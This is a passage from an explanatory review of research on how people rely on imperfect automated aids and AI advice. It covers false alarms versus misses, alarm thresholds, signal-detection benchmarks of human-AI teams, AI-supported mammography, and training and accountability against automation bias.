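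Bliss and colleagues also observed probability matching, in which the share of alarms people answer roughly equals the share that are true. This is a poor policy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true and ignoring a true alarm is as bad as answering a false one, answering 75% of them at random is right 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), whereas answering all of them is right 75% of the time. But a matching rate doesn't prove that people are guessing, because someone who checks every alarm and answers only the true ones will also answer 75% of them.

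Being able to check whether an alarm is true greatly changes how people respond to it. Bliss (2003) combined seven studies and found that people who could not check alarms were much more likely to answer every one, though some ignored them all when half or fewer were true. Manzey and colleagues (2014) ran four experiments in a simulated chemical plant, where between 10% and 90% of alarms were true. Participants who could not check often ignored alarms that were usually false. When participants could check, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took more effort, but they began to ignore alarms again when their other task became more demanding.

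### Do false alarms also make people doubt silence?

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (a 2006 report, published as a journal article in 2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether false alarms and misses each affect only one response. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while they watched a gauge for failures. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, because students had to work out whether its value had left a range that changed every 30 seconds. A failure occurred in half of the 80 trials.

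One group had no aid, and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had aids that were right in 60% of trials. One aid caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms. The other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told students which kind of error to expect.

| Aid | True alarms | Correct silences | Time to respond to an announced failure | Students' d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
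| None | – | – | 0.91 s (same trials, no alarm) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Misses only | 100% | 56% | 0.37 s | 2.61 |
| False alarms only | 56% | 100% | 1.69 s | 2.04 |

Students with the miss-prone aid answered its alarms as fast as those with the perfect aid, so misses did not reduce compliance. False alarms slowed responses about fourfold. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid were also significantly worse at detecting failures than students with no aid.

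False alarms seemed to reduce reliance too. Dixon and colleagues measured how far the target strayed in the seconds before any failure or alarm. The average was 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid and 182 with the miss-prone aid, but only about 100 to 130 in the other two groups. The students with the false-alarm-prone aid had nothing to gain by looking for missed failures, because their aid never missed one. Yet they appear to have been watching the gauge instead of the target. (The difference between 243 and 182 was not statistically significant, with only seven or eight students in each group.)

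Eye-tracking data support the same conclusion. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded where pilots looked as they flew a simulated drone. Frequent false alarms drew their eyes to the gauges and away from their other tasks. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer later tested whether reliance and compliance are independent. Schuler lists the result among those in which false alarms affected both.

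### Why false alarms might do wider damage

Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

- **Interruption:** each alarm takes attention away from other work. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 72 trials and the miss-prone aid in only eight.
- **Noticeability:** a person often recognises a false alarm at once but may not notice a miss until later, if ever. False alarms are also annoying, so they may lower trust in everything the aid does, including its silence.
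- **Preparation:** people may look at the gauge early so that they can judge the next alarm faster.

The researchers doubted that preparation was the cause, because students with the false-alarm-prone aid responded more slowly. But these students could expect an alarm in nine trials out of ten, and 44% of the alarms would be false, so looking early was reasonable to try even if it didn't save time. When the aid was correctly silent, they agreed with it 92% of the time, about as often as students with the perfect aid (93%) and more often than those with the miss-prone aid (82%). False alarms may therefore have changed where students looked without making them doubt the aid's silence.

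The noticeability explanation predicts that false alarms and misses will damage trust equally if people notice them equally easily. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) made both types of error equally easy to notice for 68 people monitoring simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid. Trust fell by similar amounts whether the aid was prone to misses or false alarms. Compliance was higher with the miss-prone aid, and reliance was higher with the false-alarm-prone aid, as Meyer's distinction predicts.

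This supports the idea that false alarms have sometimes damaged trust more than misses, in part because they are easier to notice. It does not show that compliance and reliance are independent. Compared with a perfect aid, false alarms could reduce how much people rely on the aid's silence, though by less than misses do.

### Which error does more harm?

Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms harm performance more than missed events do overall. *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid* (Sanchez, 2006) found the opposite in a simulated farm vehicle. Participants used arrow keys to correct the vehicle's course while an aid watched for deer. They could look outside by holding down another key, but could not steer while doing so.

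The aid was right in 229 of 240 15-second periods (95.4%). For half the participants, the first ten of its 11 errors were false alarms, and for the other half, the first ten were misses. The last error was of the opposite kind. Each uncaught error meant the loss of one acre of crops, so both kinds were equally serious. The participants were 60 younger adults, 60 older adults and 20 young adults with experience driving farm vehicles.

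People looked outside more during alarms if their aid mostly gave false alarms, and more during silence if it mostly missed deer. Misses harmed steering more, especially among older adults. The aid was silent about three-quarters of the time, so people who doubted its silence had far more to check than those who doubted its alarms. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 90% of trials, so doubting its alarms created more work. The more harmful error may often be the one that gives people more to check.

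Other comparisons are mixed too. Schuler describes experiments by Wickens and Colcombe (2007) in which student pilots watched for air traffic conflicts. They did better with an aid that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that made equal numbers of each. The error that damages trust more is not always the one that damages performance more. *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (Ye, Liu and Butz, 2025) found that people in a driving simulator trusted an automated car more after false alarms than after misses but handled the misses more successfully.

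### How people adapt to an aid's usual mistakes

On the simulated farm, younger adults needed about 30 minutes to stop checking most alarms when misses occurred throughout the hour, although nearly all the alarms were true. When the aid worked perfectly for the first half hour, they adapted after about 12 minutes of errors. Sanchez suggests that knowing the system well helped them recognise its pattern of errors. People also rated their trust lower when the errors were more recent, in the second half of the hour.

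Older adults checked alarms more than younger adults, even though they reported more trust in the aid. Participants with farm experience also checked alarms more than other young adults, and at least 70% of those with the miss-prone aid kept checking its alarms throughout. Those with farm experience may have been thinking of the consequences of a real collision, but they were also older than the comparison group and scored lower on several ability tests, so their farm experience may not explain the difference.

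Adapting to the aid's usual errors hurt participants' performance when it made its one untypical error. Only 17 of the 140 participants (12%) caught that error, whereas participants caught 54% of the usual kind. A person who has learned that an aid gives false alarms but does not miss deer has little reason to look outside when it is silent, and so will probably hit a deer if the aid does miss one.

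Schuler also meta-analyzed 22 studies in which people used an imperfect warning aid while doing another task. When the share of alarms that were true was 10 percentage points higher, the share of alarms people acted on without checking was 7.4 points higher. When the share of silences that were correct was 10 points higher, the share of silences people accepted without checking was 8.9 points higher. The difference between these two increases was not statistically significant. The analysis did not relate false alarms to reliance or misses to compliance, so it can't show whether the two responses are independent.

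People also checked less as the aid improved. They checked alarms more often than they followed them blindly until about 70% of alarms were true, and did the same with silence until it was correct about 60% of the time. Both figures are uncertain because only three studies reported how often people checked alarms, and only two reported how often they checked silence.

Some researchers think people react more strongly to misses than to false alarms. In an experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010), blind compliance fell by roughly 25% when the share of true alarms fell from 90% to 70%. Blind reliance fell just as much when the share of correct silences fell only from 98% to 93%. But the share of wrong alarms had tripled, from 10% to 30%, and the share of wrong silences had risen 3.5-fold, from 2% to 7%. If people judge an aid by the proportional increase in its errors, they reacted about equally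 strongly to the two changes.

### When is it right to ignore an alarm?

Ignoring an alarm is not always under-reliance. If p is the probability that the alarm is true, and the person cannot check first, answering is better when:

p × cost of ignoring a true alarm > (1 − p) × cost of answering a false one

When the officer's software raises an alarm, the chance that it is correct (p) is 16%. She should search the bag if overlooking explosives is more than about 5.2 times as bad as a needless search, which it is. A driver whose car gives equally unreliable warnings about an unlatched glove compartment could reasonably ignore them. If both people ignored their warnings, they would have the same low compliance rate, but only the officer would be under-relying on her aid.

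*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* proposes a different test, which compares the user's sensitivity with the aid's. People should rely on the aid if it discriminates better than they do, and otherwise do the task themselves. This test works when a person must choose between the two and has time to examine every case. It is too strict for an operator with other work to do, because even a mediocre alarm can indicate when to look.

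The distinction also matters for drivers. In an experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warnings once these included false alarms, whether the warnings' reliability was high or low. Ignoring the less reliable warnings may have been sensible, but some participants probably missed useful help by ignoring the more reliable ones. The same article cites a simulator study in which false alarms had a benefit, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system depended on it less and so were less affected when it failed to warn them of a critical event.

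### Where to set the threshold

A designer who cannot make an alarm more sensitive can still choose its threshold, which trades misses for false alarms. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes a mine-detecting aid with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and two threshold settings. Among 50 images with a mine and 50 without, the higher threshold gave 6 false alarms and 11 misses, and the lower threshold gave 12 false alarms and 5 misses. Both settings produced 17 errors, so the lower threshold is better if a miss is worse than a false alarm.

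That changes when mines are rare. If only 1% of 10,000 images contained a mine, the same error rates would give these results:

| Setting | Mines missed | False alarms | True alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 22 | 1,188 | 6.2% |
| Eager | 10 | 2,376 | 3.6% |

The eager setting avoids 12 misses at the price of 1,188 more false alarms, so it is better only if a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm. In general, the aid should sound when the evidence is this many times as likely with a real event as without one:

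(share of cases without an event ÷ share with one) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

This formula gives the best threshold for an aid that works alone, but an alarm helps only if someone acts on it. Suppose that operators answer 90% of alarms at the cautious setting and 75% at the eager one. They would find about 70 of the 100 mines with the cautious setting and 68 with the eager one. The eager setting finds more mines only if compliance falls by less than about 13% of its original level. The average slope in Schuler's meta-analysis would predict a much smaller fall, of about 2 percentage points, but that slope comes from laboratory tasks in which real events are usually far more common.

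The harm attributed to a false alarm should include slower responses to later alarms and disruption of other work, as well as the time spent on a needless check. For a miss, it should include all the checking people do once they stop trusting that no alarm means no problem. Designers can estimate these harms only by testing the aid with people who are also doing the rest of their job. The test must also run long enough for users to adapt, since people may learn to stop looking for misses if the alarm threshold makes them very rare.

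## How much of a good aid's value do people fail to use?

Even with the right alarm threshold, an aid may bring little benefit if users override it when it is correct. This loss is easy to overlook because someone who does a little better with an aid than without it seems to be using it well. To measure the loss, researchers have to work out how well the same person could have done with the same aid.

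### Similar photographs, opposite results

Dzindolet and colleagues describe two sets of soldier-detection experiments that seemed to reveal opposite faults. In both, students saw about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, each for about three-quarters of a second. About half of the photographs contained a soldier, and an automated detector indicated whether it had detected one in each photograph.

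In one experiment, students saw the detector's verdict before they answered. They knew that the detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on their group. They made errors 27% of the time when the detector was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right, and the detector's reliability made no clear difference to this pattern. Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that over-reliance was more common than under-reliance.

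In the other experiments, students gave an answer and rated their confidence before they saw the detector's answer. At the end, they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's on ten randomly chosen photographs, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per correct answer. Of the students told that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers.

Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the difference to the order of events, because the detector's verdict can replace a person's own search only if it comes first. But the tasks differed in other ways. A student who answers photograph by photograph can follow the detector on some and overrule it on others, whereas the choice about payment was all or nothing and came after the student had already committed to 200 answers. The stakes were also low. If a student erred on 20% of photographs and the detector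 on 10%, choosing her own answers would cost her an average of 50 cents, which she might gladly give up to be paid for her own work. When students in one of these experiments explained their choice in writing, 23% said they trusted the detector less than themselves.

The 27% and 13% also don't show that over-reliance did more damage. With the 90% reliable detector, those rates would mean about 5 errors on the 20 photographs it got wrong and 23 on the 180 it got right. Most of the errors would therefore come from overruling good advice. With the 60% reliable detector, the figures would be about 22 and 16. (These counts are approximate, because the researchers estimated the error rates from signal detection curves.)

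### The best possible result

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared people's performance with seven models of how a person and an aid might reach a joint decision. The example of the airport security officer can illustrate four of these models.

Suppose half of 1,000 test bags hold a threat. The officer has a d′ of 1.5 and no bias towards either answer. Her software is right on 93% of dangerous bags and 93% of harmless ones, which gives it a d′ of about 2.95, and its errors are independent of hers. Working alone, she is right on Φ(1.5 ÷ 2) = 77% of bags, where Φ, the inverse of z, converts standard deviations back into a proportion.

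Under the coin-flip model, she picks one of the two answers at random whenever she and the software disagree. Her accuracy is then halfway between her own and the software's, or 85%. Under the best-decides model, the more accurate of the two makes every decision, so she copies the software and scores 93%.

Under the contingent-criterion model, she judges every image herself but changes her response criterion according to the software's verdict. After an alarm, the odds of a threat are 93 to 7. She should therefore clear the bag only if a harmless bag would be more than 13 times as likely as a dangerous one to produce the image. The formulas in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* give her ideal criterion after an alarm:

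c = ln(7 ÷ 93) ÷ 1.5 = −1.72

After silence, it is +1.72. With these criteria, she stops Φ(0.75 + 1.72), or about 99.3%, of the threats the software marked. She also stops Φ(0.75 − 1.72), or about 16.5%, of those it missed. Her overall hit rate is:

0.93 × 0.993 + 0.07 × 0.165 = 0.935

She does equally well on harmless bags, so her accuracy is 93.5%.

The optimal-weighting model requires software that reports how strong its evidence is. The officer averages this with the strength of her own evidence and gives more weight to the better source. The sensitivity of the two together is:

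d′ = √(d′person² + d′aid²) = √(1.5² + 2.95²) = 3.31

This gives an accuracy of Φ(3.31 ÷ 2), or 95%. The table shows what each strategy does to the software's 70 errors and 930 correct verdicts.

| Officer's strategy | Software's errors she corrects | Correct verdicts she spoils | Errors left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the software | 54 | 211 | 227 | 77% |
| Flip a coin on disagreements | 27 | 105 | 148 | 85% |
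| Always follow it | 0 | 0 | 70 | 93% |
| Ideal use of yes/no verdicts | 12 | 6 | 65 | 93.5% |
| Ideal use of graded evidence | 34 | 13 | 49 | 95% |

(Rounding makes one row appear to be off by one.)

When the software is this much more accurate than the officer, she can get nearly all the benefit of its yes/no verdicts by copying them. Her own judgment adds more when the two are equally accurate. If the software were also right on only 77% of bags, copying it would not improve her accuracy, but ideal use of its verdicts would raise her accuracy to about 84%, and ideal use of graded evidence would raise it to about 86%.

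### What people do with a 93% reliable aid

Bartlett and McCarley ran three experiments with 113 people in total, who judged whether images of blue and orange dots contained more blue or more orange. The difference was small, because each dot had only a 52% chance of being the main colour. Participants imagined they were geologists sorting a mineral and that the aid had tested each sample's chemistry. They knew the aid was right 93% of the time, and they learned after every image whether their own answer was correct. Each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid.

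The aid raised participants' average accuracy from about 84% to 90%, but they would have done better still by copying it without looking at the images. Their d′ rose by 0.54, whereas ideal use of the aid's yes/no verdicts would have raised it by 1.23, so by this measure they obtained a bit less than half of the available benefit. They did better than the coin-flip model by 0.27 but worse than the best-decides model by 0.29.

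In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number showing how strong its evidence was, such as "Orange 2.14". Ideal use of these numbers would have raised d′ by about 1.5, but the numbers made no detectable difference. The gains were 0.48 and 0.58 with them and 0.55 without them. Participants would have done almost as well as the ideal by giving the aid's evidence and their own equal weight. They could also have used a rule of thumb, such as following the aid when its number was high and trusting themselves when it was low.

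Bartlett and McCarley suggest that participants ignored the numbers to save effort. The numbers were also hard to interpret. Given how the experiment generated them, a rating of 2.14 meant odds of about 600 to 1 that the aid was right, while 0.3 meant only about 2.5 to 1. The experimenters told participants only that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be correct.

Two explanations of how participants used the verdicts fitted the results about equally well. They may have moved their criterion in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, or they may have deferred to the aid on some images and ignored it on the rest. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, later found that a mixture of the two fitted best in a task based on numerical readings.

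If the airport officer moved her criterion only half as far as she should, she would correct 32 of the software's errors but overturn 50 of its correct verdicts. She would end up with 88 errors, compared with 70 if she copied the software every time.

### Better aids, larger losses

*Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2020) tested aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The two better aids improved people's performance, and the 60% aid did not. But people who used the 60% aid came close to the best performance possible with it, while those who used highly reliable aids fell far short of what their aids made possible.

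This happens partly because a poor aid has little value to waste. A 60% reliable aid could raise the airport officer's accuracy from 77.3% to only 78.1%, so she would lose less than one percentage point by ignoring it completely. She would lose 16 points by ignoring the 93% reliable software, and 33 points if the images were so hard that she was right on only 60% of them without help.

*Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested both halves of this prediction with 127 people, varying the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty between groups. People used the aid less well than they could have in every condition, and they fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The study attributes this to people not increasing their dependence enough as the aid improves or the task gets harder.

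A harder task does not always justify more dependence on an aid, because the aid may make more errors too. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had students use advice from an imperfect aid to steer a simulated ship away from collisions. In their second experiment, 56 students followed the advice 81% of the time on easy problems, 73% on moderate ones and 64% on hard ones. The aid's error rate rose from zero on easy problems to 27% on moderate ones and about 41% on hard ones. Following it less on hard problems was therefore sensible, at least for students who could judge those problems reasonably well themselves.

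### Is an aid below 70% reliability worse than none?

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined the results of earlier experiments and estimated that an aid has to be about 70% reliable to be better than no aid. An ideal user would never do worse with an aid, because she could ignore it, so this threshold reflects how people actually use aids. According to Pharmer and colleagues, Wickens and Dixon compared an unreliable aid to a "concrete life preserver" that people hold on to even when they could do better alone.

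No single threshold suits every task, because it depends partly on how accurate the person is. Someone who resolves disagreements by flipping a coin gains from an aid only if it is more accurate than she is. The airport officer with 77% accuracy would need an aid above 77%, but a colleague with 60% accuracy would gain from any aid above 60%.

*Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* (Monfort, 2017) confirms that the reliability an aid needs to be useful varies. In experiments with aids that help soldiers find and identify vehicles, this threshold depended on whether the aid tended to miss vehicles or give false alarms, whether the vehicles were near or far, and whether soldiers had to spot a vehicle or say what type it was. It also varied widely with the measure of performance. These conditions affected people's trust and workload less than their performance,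 so people may not have noticed when the aid was making their performance worse.

The type of error also mattered in the gauge-monitoring experiment by Dixon and colleagues. Even a 95% reliable detector can give mostly false alarms when real events are rare. The 70% figure is therefore more useful as a reason to test a mediocre aid than as a standard for approving one.

### Does trust predict use?

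People who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more, so distrust may not explain why people waste good advice, and a trust questionnaire may not identify who wastes it. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed experiments that had measured both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. In experiments that made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose about twice as fast as dependence.

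In the first ship experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, with 72 students, the correlation between trust and following the advice was 0.45, so trust accounted for about 20% of the differences between students. A trust rating given once, at the end of the session, is imprecise, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. But the students' behaviour also depended on things that a general rating cannot capture, such as a navigation rule they had learned that favours turning right to pass behind the other ship. They followed correct advice to turn right 82% of the time and correct advice to turn left only 61% of the time, although the same aid gave both.

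Pharmer and colleagues wanted compliance to be closer to the aid's reliability of 87.5%, but matching the two is not ideal, for the same reason that probability matching is a poor policy with alarms. A student who followed a random 87.5% of the advice would be right about 78% of the time, even if rejecting wrong advice always meant choosing correctly. A student who followed all of it would be right 87.5% of the time.

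Use can also change while trust stays the same. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, analysed data from 80 people who judged coloured images before and after seeing an aid's advice. Over 300 images, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Trust ratings did not change significantly in either group. When people disagreed with the aid, they tended to switch to its answer more often over time in the first group and less often in the second, but the rate changed by only about two or three percentage points for every ten-point change in reliability. Their behaviour followed the aid's quality better than their ratings did, but far too weakly.

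### People and AI in more realistic tasks

The dot experiments used simple images and an aid whose errors were unrelated to the person's own. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested whether people also waste good advice in a wider range of tasks. It combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations.

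People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The second comparison is demanding because researchers identify the better of the two from the same results, so luck tends to inflate its score. Still, the result depended strongly on which was better. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

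One of the studies they reviewed shows both patterns with the same AI accuracy and a similar pool of participants:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 64% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 77% |

With the hotel reviews, people's performance fell between the coin-flip and best-decides models, as it did with the coloured dots. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. A tendency to favour one's own answer would contribute to the same pattern, since it does little harm to someone who is usually right. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems reviewed, so this tendency could often have affected the outcome.

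Newer AI has not removed the gap. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the person or the AI, whichever did better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. In an exploratory analysis, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but tasks that are easy to divide may differ in other ways.

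In medicine, a more accurate AI does not necessarily make doctors more accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 92%. The trial used written cases, so the gap might differ with real patients.

### Counting the same evidence twice

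In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025), Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, describes an experiment with more than 225 radiologists. An AI trained on about a quarter of a million X-rays was more accurate than roughly three-quarters of them, yet showing them its assessments did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists did move their own assessments towards the AI's, but they became more accurate only when its assessment was confident, and less accurate when it was uncertain.

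Moehring and colleagues found two biases. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its assessment as independent of their own although both came from the same image. Suppose that 10% of patients have pneumonia. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30%. The AI also says 30%, entirely because of the same shadow. The AI has added nothing, so her estimate should stay at 30%. If she treats its answer as separate evidence, the odds become:

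(1 ÷ 9) × 3.86 × 3.86 = 1.65

The odds of pneumonia are 1 ÷ 9 before anyone looks at the image, and the shadow multiplies them by 3.86, which gives 0.43, or a 30% chance. Her odds of 1.65 mean a 62% chance, so she may now treat a patient who probably doesn't have pneumonia.

The ideal-performance formulas assume that the person and the aid make independent errors, as in the dot experiments, where the aid had supposedly tested the mineral's chemistry. When both examine the same evidence, each can add less to the other's judgment, so the formulas overestimate how much of the aid's value people fail to use.

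A related experiment with fact-checkers found a different cause. They sometimes overruled an AI that gave a statement a 95% chance of being true, and they did worse than the AI alone when it was very confident. Most of their loss came from overestimating the accuracy of their own information. Showing them the AI's track record might therefore do little unless they also learned how often they were wrong.

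### A quiz where the team did better

Teams of experienced quiz players used AI much more successfully in *AI, Take the Wheel*. In one part of the contest, the players agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI teammates and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, while someone who always knew which of the two AIs to pick would have scored 77.6%.

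Several features of the contest helped. The organisers wanted questions that exposed different weaknesses in people and AI, so each could make up for some of the other's weaknesses. A player can also often recognise a correct answer that she could not recall, whereas an airport officer cannot so easily confirm a mark on an image. In about half of the cases, the team had no answer or lacked confidence in its own, and in those cases it adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time. The players also improved with practice. When the two AIs disagreed, the teams' rate of choosing the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament.

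In another part of the contest, the first player to respond got to answer, and teams could silence an AI teammate that kept giving wrong answers. Eight of the nine teams gained points by doing this, and they got 79% of the points they could have gained with perfect foresight. Only 9% of their decisions came at the best moment, but choosing roughly the right moment was usually enough.

### AI in breast cancer screening

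*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI support can improve results in ordinary clinical work. The Swedish trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with AI support or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it. They correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups.

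The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Under the trial's rule, described in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, this cut the number of readings by 44%. The trial cannot separate the benefit of the marks from the benefit of directing radiologists' attention to the riskiest images. But because the AI's score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, part of the AI's value did not depend on whether a radiologist accepted its opinion.

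Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. If all of the additional 1.4 cancers would otherwise have been diagnosed before the next screening, cancers diagnosed between screenings should have fallen by about 1.4 per 1,000. They fell only from 1.76 to 1.55, and that difference was not statistically significant. Many of the additional cancers would therefore probably have appeared later or, in some cases, might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

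It also had no group screened by AI alone, so it cannot show how much of the AI's ability the radiologists used. Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, made that comparison. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists did, and one radiologist working with AI found 104% as many. The radiologist with AI therefore found about 6% more cancers than AI alone, but both figures have wide confidence intervals, so the true difference could be much smaller.

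## Which measures reduce these errors?

A measure that makes people more cautious about an aid will usually lead them to reject more of its advice, both right and wrong. A fair test therefore has to count both the wrong advice people accept and the right advice they reject. Raees and Papangelis cite a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

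Suppose that an aid is right 90% of the time and that a new training course changes its users' error rates as follows:

| | Errors when aid is wrong | Errors when aid is right | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 27% | 13% | 14.4% |
| After | 17% | 15% | 15.2% |

The course removes more than a third of the errors on wrong advice, but it also adds errors on right advice, which is nine times as common, so people make more errors overall. With this aid, a rise of 1.1 points in the error rate on right advice cancels a fall of 10 points in the error rate on wrong advice. The course would reduce total errors if the aid were right less than about 83% of the time. It would also be worthwhile with the 90% aid if errors on wrong advice did more than 1.8 times as much harm as errors on right advice.

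Over-reliance and under-reliance may also need different remedies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares US military cadets with the general public, concludes that reducing automation bias does not necessarily reduce algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject even good advice from a machine.

### Telling users how reliable the aid is

The simplest way to correct a wrong expectation is to tell users what to expect. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested this in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, using an aid meant to stop soldiers from shooting their own side. Such aids recognise a friendly target only if it carries a working transponder. If they get no reply, they report "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a neutral person or a friend with broken equipment.

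As in baggage screening, the best response criterion depends on how common threats are. A soldier should require more evidence before firing if six in ten unknown targets are enemies than if nine in ten are, but she can't adjust for this without knowing the proportion.

In one experiment, 24 participants did a simulated identification task with and without an aid whose reliability varied. The researchers told half of them how reliable the aid was, and this half adjusted their criterion to its reliability more appropriately than the others did. Such an adjustment can reduce total errors, whereas a general warning may only exchange one kind of error for another.

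Participants who believed the aid was more reliable trusted it more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more. But belief in its reliability did not correlate with reliance. The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest correlation. Still, the people who judged coloured dots with a 93% reliable aid also knew how reliable it was, and they gained less than half of the available benefit.

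Telling people how reliable an aid is overall takes almost no time, but the figure has to be accurate for the setting where they use it. An overall figure also doesn't show them which pieces of advice are wrong.

### Letting trainees see the aid fail

People who have only been told that an aid can fail may not act on the warning. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared a warning with direct experience of failures. The researchers recruited 24 engineering students, and later excluded one, to supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair.

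All the students learned that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid missed two of ten faults for half the students and none for the others. In the 100-minute test that followed, it handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. It later missed another fault and misdiagnosed the last one.

| Failure in the test | Error rate, warning only | Error rate, warning and experience |
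|---|---|---|
| First missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Experience made a large difference to the first missed fault. By the second, the students who had only been warned had caught up, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) likewise found that failures affect people's later behaviour more than good experiences do.

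The benefit did not extend to the wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from the same research group that had the opposite result. The aid gave wrong diagnoses during training, and trainees later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look harder for faults it had missed. In Lee and See's terms, the trainees' trust had high functional specificity, because they learned to doubt only the function they had seen fail. Trainees therefore probably need to see each of an aid's main functions fail.

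Even thorough checking did not always help, as a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened all the information they needed to reject it. Checking also adds work. While nothing was wrong, students who had experienced misses called up information about 19 times a minute, compared with about 14 times for the others, and they also had two other tasks to do.

These results seem to conflict with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The fall from 80% to 18% contradicts that conclusion if it means that training has no effect. But the results are consistent with it if "prevented" means eliminated, because 18% of the students with experience still overlooked the first missed fault.

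The content of training seems to matter a great deal. In Skitka's experiment with individuals and pairs, teaching students about omission and commission errors reduced only commission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's on-screen instructions reduced neither. A reminder to check gives people no new information about what might go wrong, and they soon see that checking usually finds nothing.

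*What is Human in Judgment?* gives more reason for hope about training, because the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public. But people who enter a military academy differ from the public in many ways besides their training, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference is due to training.

### Holding people accountable

Students who felt that an aid had taken over some of their responsibility made more errors, which suggests that holding them accountable might help. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students showed less automation bias when held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

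Accountability had no such significant effect on the airline pilots in the study by Mosier and colleagues, possibly because professional pilots already expect to answer for their decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accountability, the task and the interface among the factors that seem to affect how strong automation bias is and how long it lasts.

Accountability can lead people to under-rely on automation, depending on which errors they have to answer for. If a hospital investigates only the cases in which a doctor followed wrong advice from an automated aid, its doctors can protect themselves by overruling the aid whenever they have a slight doubt, including many times when it is right. Holding doctors accountable for all errors, including overruling correct advice, doesn't create this incentive.

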